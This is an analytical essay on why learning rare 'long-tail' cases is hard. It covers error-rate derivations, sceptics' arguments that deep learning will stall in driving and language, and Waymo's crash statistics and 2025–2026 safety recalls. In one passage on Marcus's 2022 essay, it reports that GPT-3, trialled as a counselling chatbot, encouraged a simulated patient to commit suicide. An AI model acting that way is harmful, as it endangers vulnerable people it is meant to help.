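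Hutter then gave the kinds a Zipf distribution. Its exponent, called s in the earlier formula and β here, has to be greater than 1 because the list of kinds is endless. After n cases, the learner has probably seen the kinds whose probability is above 1/n and missed most of those below it. The boundary is at a rank of about n^(1/β). The total probability of all kinds beyond rank *i* is roughly proportional to i^(−(β−1)). Putting the boundary into this expression gives

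error ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β)

When β = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. When β = 1.25, it falls as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much. Hutter's simulations, run with exponents of 2 and 1.1, closely matched the formula.

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) derive a rate half as fast for a small neural network. Their company, Mobileye, sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It published the essay in May 2026, on the same day it announced two tools for finding and simulating rare events, and the essay ends by directing readers to one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore have a commercial interest in concluding that collecting more data is not enough, but their derivation is public and anyone can check it.

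They start from the observation that driving often allows several correct actions. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but a recording shows only the choice one driver made. In their model, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, and the training data show one at random. The other 10% are rare examples that follow a Zipf distribution, each with a single fixed answer. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch.

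Take a rare example with probability p. In T steps of training it appears about pT times, and each time it pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so its signal grows in proportion to pT. Meanwhile, the common examples keep pushing the weights towards whichever answer happened to appear, even if the network already knows that both are equally likely. These pushes cancel on average, but they add up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows as √T. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters to the rare example, so the noise is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is then p√(Td). For the network to learn the example reliably, this ratio has to be at least about 1, which means that

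T ≳ 1/(d p²)

As in the rough calculation for the curse of rarity, an example that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much training.

The last step brings in the Zipf distribution. If the network has learned every kind up to rank *i*, the error ε that remains is proportional to i^(−(β−1)), and the rarest kind it has learned has a probability proportional to i^(−β). In terms of the error, this probability is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting it for p shows that T has to grow as 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)), or in other words that

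error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

| β | Memorising learner: error falls as | Data needed to halve it | Neural network: error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much | T^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as much |

Reducing the network's error a hundredfold would take 100 million times as much data if β = 2, and 10^20 times as much if β = 1.25, which is more than any company could collect.

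The rare examples in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model have fixed answers, so a lookup table trained on the same data would learn each one the first time it appeared. Their claim that the slow rate reflects "fundamental information-theoretic limits" is therefore too strong. Hutter also found that noisy labels did not change the rate for Zipf data, because each kind of example has its own entry in the table and noise in one entry does not affect the others. The extra factor of two comes from storing everything in shared weights and training them by stochastic gradient descent.

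Even for that method, the derivation is incomplete. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the neurons that handle rare examples switch off when a common one appears, so common examples don't update them. The noise must therefore disrupt learning earlier, before the network has separated common examples from rare ones, but they do not work out how long that phase lasts. They also conjecture, without proving it, that deeper networks would learn even more slowly.

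They cite the Chinchilla law, a result on how language models improve with scale, as evidence that real systems learn this slowly, with an exponent below 0.1. But the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), gives an exponent of about 0.28 for data. It fits a model's loss, the average penalty when predicting the next token, as a constant plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with the amount of data. With an exponent of 0.28, reducing the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, far less than 10^20 times. An exponent just below 0.1 appears in an earlier paper from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which did not subtract a constant. Neither paper measures how often a model gives wrong answers, so their exponents can't be applied directly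 to a car's error rate.

The choice of β for language is also doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as a moderate tail, like that of natural language, but Hutter puts the exponent for word frequencies at about 1. With β = 1, both formulas give a rate of zero, so more data would not reduce the error. Language models have improved a great deal with more data, so either words are the wrong units to count or the models do more than memorise them one at a time.

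### When one fix repairs many kinds

Koopman's second fleet has to encounter each of its 100,000 kinds of rare event separately. Suppose instead that the kinds belong to 100 families of 1,000, and that fixing one kind fixes its whole family. Each family then occurs once per 100 million miles, which puts the second fleet in the same position as the first. The table shows what a billion miles of testing would achieve with families of different sizes.

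| Kinds repaired by each fix | Number of families | Surprises remaining after a billion miles | Average miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 22 billion |

The number of kinds of rare event therefore matters much less than how many of them each fix repairs. If each fix repairs ten kinds, the company is hardly better off, but if each repairs a thousand, the problem almost disappears.

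*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rare problems differ so much that "patching one won't fix the others". Its example is a driverless car with 100 subsystems, in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. The post counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong, but this includes the same six subsystems many times over in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far too many to fix one by one.

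One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. The commenter thought real failures look more like a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. A better way of telling the two apart would help on many streets and with many bicycles, whatever the other subsystems were doing. Another commenter argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which testing can sometimes achieve without dealing with the whole tail. Koopman took a similar view of the goal in 2026, writing that the question had always been whether companies could catch enough edge cases, rather than every one, for people to accept the remaining risk. Koopman thought this was easily a decade away, if it was possible at all.

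*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memorising learner with a model in which a small set of hidden rules generates the data. The rules replace each symbol with a group of symbols, then replace each of those in turn, over several levels. A network that learns the rules can handle combinations it has never seen. With v symbols, m possible replacements for each and L levels, its error drops sharply at a number of examples proportional to v × m^L. With eight symbols, four replacements for each, three levels and two symbols in every group, the rules can produce 131,072 different inputs, but v × m^L is only 512. A memorising learner would have to see most of the 131,072 inputs before it did well.

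This example is tidier than roads or languages, some of whose rules are themselves rare, but it shows that counting possible cases can greatly overstate how many a system has to see. Such an overstatement can't occur in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, because the answers to its rare examples are arbitrary and learning one gives no clue to the others.

Mobileye's own product relies on rare cases having something in common. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor, which starts with a failure, proposes a cause and searches recordings for similar scenes to test it. In one example, the cars' software underrates small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Mobileye can then train on the whole group, using a second tool, Genario, to simulate more variations in shape, position, light and weather. Meteor ignores combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur.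 The announcement doesn't report how many failures a typical fix removes, so readers can't tell from it which row of the table a real fleet is in.

Statisticians have adapted the Good–Turing method to cases that are similar but not identical. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces the chance of meeting a new kind with the chance of meeting a case that lies further than a chosen distance from every earlier case. The share of observations with no neighbour within that distance gives an estimate of this chance. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, estimates the chance that the next case will be close to one that has appeared exactly k times, and proves that letting these neighbourhoods overlap does not increase the order of the worst-case error.

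A company could use such methods to find out how often its cars encounter something unlike anything in their records, but it would first have to decide what counts as similar. Koopman's two stop-sign scenes look almost identical but call for different responses, so appearance is a poor guide to which cases a fix will repair. Engineers could test this more directly by fixing one kind of failure and measuring the change on related kinds that they deliberately left out of training.

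In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary he posted in 2018 for a paper on the subject, Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help. But he worries that the real world might still produce too many unrelated surprises for a company to handle just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The company would also need cars that can recognise unfamiliar situations and stay safe until they, or somebody else, can work out what to do.

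## The argument from road edge cases to the limits of deep learning

Koopman's worry was about roads, but other sceptics had doubts about deep learning in general. The full argument, from roads to chatbots, has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Roads produce more kinds of rare event than any training set contains.
2. Deep learning fails on cases unlike its training data.
3. Driving systems will therefore stall below the reliability they need.
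4. Language and other open-ended tasks have long tails of the same kind.
5. Rare failures matter as much in those tasks as they do on the road.

Conclusion: deep learning will stall in those tasks too.

Premises 1 to 3 form the edge-case argument that rare road events block driverless cars because deep learning cannot handle them. Premises 4 and 5 extend this argument to other fields.

The first two premises are not enough to support premise 3, which also requires that the failures be common and serious enough to matter and that companies be unable to avoid them. A car that waits when it doesn't recognise something may get through an unfamiliar event unharmed, and a company can keep its cars off the worst streets.

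The conclusion doesn't need premise 3. If deep learning fails on unfamiliar cases, and language is full of unfamiliar cases where failure has serious consequences, then language systems have a serious problem whether or not driverless cars ever work. Driving matters to the argument mainly as evidence for premise 2, and a stalled rollout of driverless cars would be good evidence only if the cause was unfamiliar events rather than, for example, the price of sensors.

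The best-known sceptics each defended some of these premises. In 2018 Gary Marcus, the most prominent, reasoned in the opposite direction, from chatbots to cars.

### Inside and outside the training space

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) makes the most detailed case for premise 2. It describes a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one node for each digit. All the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would output 14.

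In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so no training example had required the last output node to switch on. What the network had learned about the other digits did not carry over to the last one. Marcus calls the region around the examples the "training space". A network can work out new answers within that space by interpolating between old ones, but these networks could not extrapolate beyond it.

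Marcus argued that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness, and some of the evidence came from language tasks. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 models on questions about short passages. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

With binary numbers, anyone can see which cases lie outside the training space. A street scene or a paragraph is harder to classify because it resembles the training examples in some ways and differs from them in others. Without a way to measure how far a case is from the training data, a critic can attribute any failure to extrapolation after the fact. Koopman's claim that every mistake reveals an edge case is circular in the same way.

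Marcus also conceded that infinite data and computing power might leave little need for any technique besides deep learning, but objected that real data are always finite. A central question in the dispute is therefore how much of the tail an enormous but finite collection of text can cover.

The paper describes open-ended language understanding as a mapping from a potentially infinite range of sentences to an equally vast array of meanings, and calls deep learning "a square peg slammed into a round hole" for that problem. It also lists questions that need common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and says that deep learning has "little to offer such problems". Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, rather than abandoning it. He predicted that deep learning alone would not be enough for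 language, but gave no date and no level of performance that it would fail to reach.

Marcus discussed driverless cars mainly in a passage on hype. He wrote that chatbots had already disappointed people, and that if driverless cars did too, the whole field could face a "sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". He was forecasting how investors and the public might react, and did not treat trouble on the roads as evidence about language.

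### From chatbots to cars

Six months later, Marcus was the main sceptic in *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (Brandom, 2018), the Verge article that contained Ng's remarks about pogo sticks. Brandom presents premise 2 in a stronger form than Marcus's paper does, writing that the training data must include "nearly every scenario the algorithm will encounter". The article's example is an image classifier that cannot recognise an ocelot without seeing thousands of pictures of ocelots, even if it has seen plenty of house cats and jaguars. In Marcus's paper, by contrast, networks can handle new cases that fall between familiar ones.

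Marcus then cited chatbots as a technology that had already failed. "We were promised chat bots in 2015," he told Brandom, but "they're not any good because it's not just a matter of collecting data". He was unsure whether self-driving cars would fail too. He called them "a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer", since nobody yet knew how unpredictable driving was. But he thought deep learning would do badly to the extent that surprising new things happened on the road.

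The article's clearest statement of premise 3 is Brandom's own argument that, unless cars can generalise, they will face each strange scenario as if for the first time, and their accidents will not "get less common or less dangerous as time goes on". This conclusion is too strong even if cars cannot generalise. In Koopman's example of a fleet with only 100 kinds of surprise, engineers can still remove nearly all of them by fixing each kind separately. Brandom's conclusion is roughly right for the fleet with 100,000 kinds. In a blog post about the article, Brooks tended to agree with its pessimism about driverless cars and with the problems it raised for AI.

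The crashes in the article also only partly fit the argument. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Its software had classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, which suggests that it had trouble recognizing her. But Mary Cummings, a professor at Duke University, told The Verge that the emergency braking was off because the sensor had given too many false alarms. A car that braked for unidentified objects might have avoided her even without classifying her correctly.

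Brandom also reported that many companies were adding hand-written rules to their cars. Premise 2 is about deep learning, but premise 3 is about complete driving systems, which may combine deep learning with other methods. A combined system might succeed even if Marcus was right about neural networks.

In an interview published by Packt, Marcus doubted that more data alone would make a car accurate enough for Manhattan. He said the car might reach 99.99%, but that this would be "much worse than humans". Whether he is right depends on what the percentage measures. If it means one error in 10,000 miles, and every error causes a crash, the car would crash about 50 times as often as human drivers, who have a reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles by the RAND study's figures. If it means one error in 10,000 camera frames, a car that records 1,200 frames per mile would make an error about every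 eight miles. But most errors don't cause crashes, and many last for only a frame or two.

### Common sense as a shared cause

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed long tails in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), which the magazine Nautilus excerpted. He calls a distribution long-tailed if it has events that are "extremely rare individually but remain significant overall". In the excerpt, he warns against the engineering strategy of starting with the most common cases, moving on to less common ones and stopping at, say, 99.9%. This strategy works for learning to walk, but in a long-tailed domain it may never reach some of the events that matter most.

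Levesque illustrates this with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers. Most are tiny, but a thousand are around 100 trillion, which brings the average to 100,000. Someone estimating the average by sampling gets about 100 after ten numbers. The estimate rises to about 1,000 when a number as large as a million turns up, and to 10,000 after a number as large as 10 billion. It then stays there until the sample includes a billion numbers. By then the sampler seems to have overwhelming evidence, but the estimate is still ten times too low.

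If each number stands for the deaths a new technology would cause in a year, stopping too early could be disastrous. An average of 10,000 deaths looks better than the roughly 36,000 deaths on American roads each year, but the true average of 100,000 is much worse.

Levesque's definition would cover a long tail of many kinds of rare events, but the example, like Koopman's lottery, is about extreme values. The extract supports a general version of premise 1, that a system that learns only from samples may never encounter some important rare events. It contains no prediction about chatbots.

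According to the publisher's description of Levesque's book, learning from large amounts of data powers driverless cars, while common sense helps people when a situation departs from earlier patterns. Its examples are a washed-out bridge and a barista who has run out of soy milk. The first is a road event and the second could come up in an ordinary conversation, so a lack of common sense might explain failures in both driving and language.

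Davis and Marcus made this case at length in an earlier review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), arguing that language, vision and robotics all depend on common sense. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass if it finds a dead cockroach there. A translation program needs to know that "working" means labouring when it describes an electrician but functioning when it describes a telephone. Google Translate got this right in short sentences but wrong when a few extra words separated the noun from "working".

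If one missing ability causes all these failures, premise 4 does not require a comparison between the tails of driving and language. One weakness of this argument is that a system might learn common sense in one field before the other, even if both need it. People write a great deal about everyday life, so a language model could learn from text much of what a car would take far longer to learn from its cameras.

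In 2011, Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". The system has to decide whom "they" refers to, and changing that one word changes the answer. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance did so in 2018, scoring 57.1% on the original 285 examples. A year later, a language model with further training scored 90.1%, close to human performance.

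Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Marcus, accept in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several such systems had passed 90% by 2019. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that a system can exploit weaknesses in the test without having human-level intelligence. Even so, within two years of Levesque's book, deep learning succeeded on a task that was supposed to require common sense. Either the models had learned some of the relevant knowledge from text or the task required less of it than expected, and in both cases the sceptics needed a harder test.

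In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) called driverless cars a good example of brittleness, the tendency to fail just outside an area of expertise, because the cars had "no common sense to fall back on". They also mentioned the blunders of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. They argued that collecting facts is not enough, because common sense also involves knowing when to break off a routine and which past experience to use. They wanted researchers to step back from building ever larger training sets and study common sense in its own right. They did not predict how far language models would get without common sense.

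### From a stop sign to GPT-3

By 2022 Marcus was also using failures in driving to argue about language systems. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for Nautilus, describes a Tesla in "Full Self-Driving" mode that came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car didn't recognise the person, who was partly hidden by the sign, or the sign, which was not in its usual place, and the human driver had to take over. After describing two more mistakes by image-recognition systems, Marcus wrote that impressive language systems "often fall into the same trap".

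The main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Marcus and Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and can't smell anything because of a cold. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

GPT-3's error resembles the Tesla's less than Marcus suggests. The car failed to recognise familiar objects in an unusual arrangement, whereas GPT-3 had no trouble with the words. Its ending may have come from stories in which someone sniffs a suspicious drink that turns out to be poisoned. A system trained to continue text can produce a likely ending for such a story without checking whether grape juice is harmful. Both systems may have relied on superficial patterns, but a shortage of similar examples explains the Tesla's error better than GPT-3's.

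The essay also supports part of premise 5. Marcus thought deep learning was fine for tasks like finding a rabbit photo on a phone, where an occasional mistake hardly matters, but not for radiology or driving, where one error "can cost a life". Errors in language can be serious too, and the essay reports that GPT-3, in a trial as a counselling chatbot, encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. By this reasoning, how serious an error is depends on the use, and many uses of a chatbot are more like finding a rabbit photo than driving.

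Marcus predicted that deep learning would be only a small part of trustworthy AI, and suggested that scaling (improving models by adding data and computing power) was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He also argued from language back to cars. He cited research in which larger language models had made less progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and said that such signs should alarm the driverless-car industry. Language models improved rapidly after the essay appeared, and any limit to scaling was further away than Marcus suspected.

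In 2023, California regulators allowed two companies to run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus objected that the cars still could not cope with edge cases. One had just got stuck in concrete, and Marcus took this to show that "there's always something new" however much data a company collects, which is premise 1. He also cited ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operators, but this was a communications failure and not obviously an edge case. He acknowledged that rain and snow had become less of a problem since 2016.

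The essay predicted "reprises" of the cars' troubles in automated doctors, psychiatrists, virtual assistants and home robots, "probably for years to come". This links driving to language more directly than the earlier texts did, but it is a prediction of troublesome products rather than an end to progress. A technology can keep improving and still fail embarrassingly for years, partly because people start using it for harder things.

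Marcus's later essay *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* comes closest to making the whole argument. Marcus argues that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers", meaning cases far from its training examples. He quotes Koopman on a car that crashed into an overturned double trailer because its training had not included pictures of one. He then blames the same weakness for the failings of generative AI, which produces text and images, and predicts that its industry will collapse.

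Even here, Marcus applies premise 2 to driving and language separately and uses driving as a vivid example, so the argument about language does not really depend on the one about driving. The essay does not compare the long tails of the two fields, as premise 4 requires, or show that their errors are equally serious.

Marcus thinks cars lack an abstract rule such as "don't run into big things". But a car can apply this rule only after it has detected something big in its path, and by Koopman's account the system had trouble with that detection. The essay's example from arithmetic is more convincing. Language models often made mistakes when multiplying large numbers, because no training set can contain every such problem. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, but a calculator can multiply any of them with one procedure. However, the same example can also be used against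 premise 4, because a system that learns the procedure, or uses a calculator when needed, no longer faces a long tail of multiplication problems.

### Driving as a lower bound on general intelligence

In May 2019, Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't arrive before a system that drives as well as a person. Brooks took AGI to mean AI with human-level capabilities, which ought to include driving. Progress on driverless cars was slow, and Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, who had left Google and was running the self-driving company Aurora, as expecting them to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". If Urmson was right, AGI was at least that far away.

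Brooks believed that edge cases were delaying driverless cars. But the argument about AGI does not depend on why the cars are late, and it is not about long tails in language. In the comments, Brooks described its form as "A is strictly a superset of B", where A is everything a person can do and B is driving. A chatbot's abilities do not have to include driving. It can answer legal questions or write programs without being able to park a car, so the argument puts no limit on chatbots.

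The argument is logically valid for AGI, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate for driving. If Urmson's figure meant the time until a machine could drive like a person, AGI would arrive no earlier than 2049 to 2069. Brooks also called a group of experts "wildly optimistic" for predicting AGI around 2099 on average, although that date is well after the lower bound. His criticism depends on a further belief that AGI will come much later than human-level driving, which he gives no argument for in the post.

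A forecast for driving also has to be consistent with a forecast for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in ten years should expect machines that can drive by then, since AGI would be able to drive. That person has no reason to accept a longer estimate for driving unless it already allows for the possibility that AGI comes first.

Urmson seems to have meant that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread fully. In The Verge's April 2019 interview, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", after which the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". In June, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* (2019), he told Slate that Americans would start to see driverless cars in a handful of cities in about five to ten years, and that it would take 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere".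 That December, in Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019), he again expected the first few hundred or thousand cars within five years.

A reader raised this in the comments under Brooks's post and quoted several of Urmson's interviews. Brooks replied that the early cars would work only in limited areas, and that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, the ability to drive anywhere, when he said 30 to 50 years. Urmson did not say that in the quoted remarks. In The Verge he grouped Levels 4 and 5 together as the point at which a passenger could sleep in the car. Brooks's reading is possible, because cars that are "everywhere" would need to drive almost everywhere. But the spread of a technology also depends on factories, prices, laws and how long people keep their old cars. Decades could pass between the first car that drives as well as a person and the time when most cars do, and only the first date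 sets a lower bound on the date of AGI.

Waymo's robotaxis don't settle the matter either, since they operate at Level 4. They do show that the first driverless cars can arrive much sooner than driverless cars that work everywhere.

### Evidence that would refute each premise

All five premises make empirical claims, but most need a sharper definition before anyone can test them.

Premise 1 is almost automatically true if every small difference counts as a new kind of event. It becomes testable if events count as different kinds only when a car needs separate training to handle them. A company could then track what share of the unexpected events its cars encounter are of a new kind. If that share fell close to zero and stayed there as the cars drove more miles in varied conditions, premise 1 would be false for those conditions.

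One clear counterexample would disprove the strong form of premise 2, that deep learning always fails on unfamiliar cases. A more reasonable version is that errors become much more common as cases get further from the training data. Researchers could test this in language, as in driving, by counting the training examples that resemble each test case. If a model did about as well on questions with no close match in the training data as on equally difficult questions with many close matches, the premise would be wrong for that kind of task.

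Sceptics and their critics would also have to agree on what counts as deep learning. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, so a sceptic could say that a language model that uses a calculator supports his view. A critic could reply that the network learned when to use the calculator and how to interpret the result. Both descriptions are accurate, but if such combinations keep improving, the prediction that language systems will stall is wrong.

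A fleet with no human drivers on board would settle premise 3 if it had fewer serious crashes than people do over enough miles of comparable roads. It would not necessarily refute premise 2, because its safety might come from hand-written rules, remote assistance or a carefully chosen operating area. If a company went bankrupt because its cars were too expensive, that would be weak evidence about premise 3.

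A list of strange questions that people have asked chatbots is not enough to support Premise 4. The premise would fail if rare requests made up a small share of all requests, weighted by importance, or if rare language tasks had much more in common with one another than rare road events do. Researchers could compare the two fields by leaving some rare cases out of training in each.

Premise 5 depends partly on values, because people may disagree about how much harm a wrong answer does. But researchers can measure how often users catch an error before acting on it, how easily they can undo the damage and how much harm the remaining errors do. If most rare mistakes in one use of language models did little harm or were easy to catch, the premise would be false for that use, though it could still be true for another, such as medical advice.

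The conclusion that deep learning will stall can't be tested without a date and a measure, because any amount of progress so far is compatible with a stall that begins next year. A sceptic could name a set of rare tasks and a score that no system based mainly on deep learning would reach by a certain year. Brooks made this kind of prediction about cars in 2019, when he forecast that there would be no Tesla taxis without human safety drivers on regular streets at the end of 2020. None of the predictions about language in Marcus's essays was as easy to check.

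## How driverless fleets have coped with rare events

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's safety data. By August it had nearly 4,000 cars, up from about 700 early in 2025, and was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article republished in The Star. This record is long enough to test two premises of the sceptics' argument, that roads produce more kinds of rare event than any training set contains (premise 1) and that driving systems will therefore stall below the reliability they need (premise 3).

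Other American fleets are much smaller. In August, Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577, and Tesla's safety monitors sometimes took the wheel, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. Amazon's Zoox had only just begun charging for rides, in Las Vegas. Baidu's driverless service, Apollo Go, operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, but American crash reports and recall filings do not cover it.

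### Crashes compared with human drivers

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars' crash rate per million miles with that of average human drivers in the same areas. The rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

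| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row amounts to three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have played a part in such a small count, but the 95% confidence interval only goes up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The count may also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it gets the police report.

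The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total vehicle miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

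NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. The researchers did not correct the human rates for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.

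The benchmark also favours Waymo in other ways. It includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone, and many older cars with fewer safety features. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used only cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as the benchmark and still found 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles. The reduction also varies by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

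Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive 275 million miles before such a comparison was meaningful. The figures also leave out any incident in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as the car blocking a fire engine or two other vehicles colliding as they swerve around it.

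Kusano and colleagues used the same methods in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported. Waymo also reported that the paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, the same reduction as at 271 million. The cars' injury crash rate relative to human drivers must therefore have stayed about the same over the last hundred million miles, even as the company expanded.

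Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told The New York Times that software from one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. Waymo's crash rates are consistent with this. If the cars had to learn each city's rare events separately, they should do worst where they have driven least. But Austin, with 21 million miles, has the lowest rate of injury crashes of Waymo's five areas, at 0.52 per million miles. Atlanta, with under 9 million miles, has a rate of 0.81, slightly lower than that of Los Angeles, with 67 million. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven crashes, so it could easily change.

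On ordinary streets in these areas, then, premise 3 is false if the required standard is the rate at which average drivers hurt people.

### Five recalls in twelve months

Waymo issued five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In an American recall, a company formally reports a safety defect and its remedy. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it can update the software or restrict where the cars drive without bringing them back to a garage.

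| Date | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopping for a school bus, then driving on too soon | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing for flood water but not stopping | Avoiding places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | New software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
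| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger who rode in a Waymo that May told The New York Times that the car swerved through cones and sped up in the closed lane, passing a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop.

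Waymo took its cars off the freeways and sent new software to all of them by 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. But Waymo's cars had another 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. A spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had come after corrective action over the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

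The school-bus fault had a different cause, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, but the software calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved them on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo also reported 12 police citations and no collisions, and said that every car had a corrected version by 17 November.

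The correction does not seem to have been enough. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Robot Report wrote that five of the Austin incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that it had dealt with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. It also tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train the cars, according to a March 2026 Wired report that Koopman cites. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) on Bot Mutiny,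 a little-known blog. If so, violations may have become less common, but cars can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

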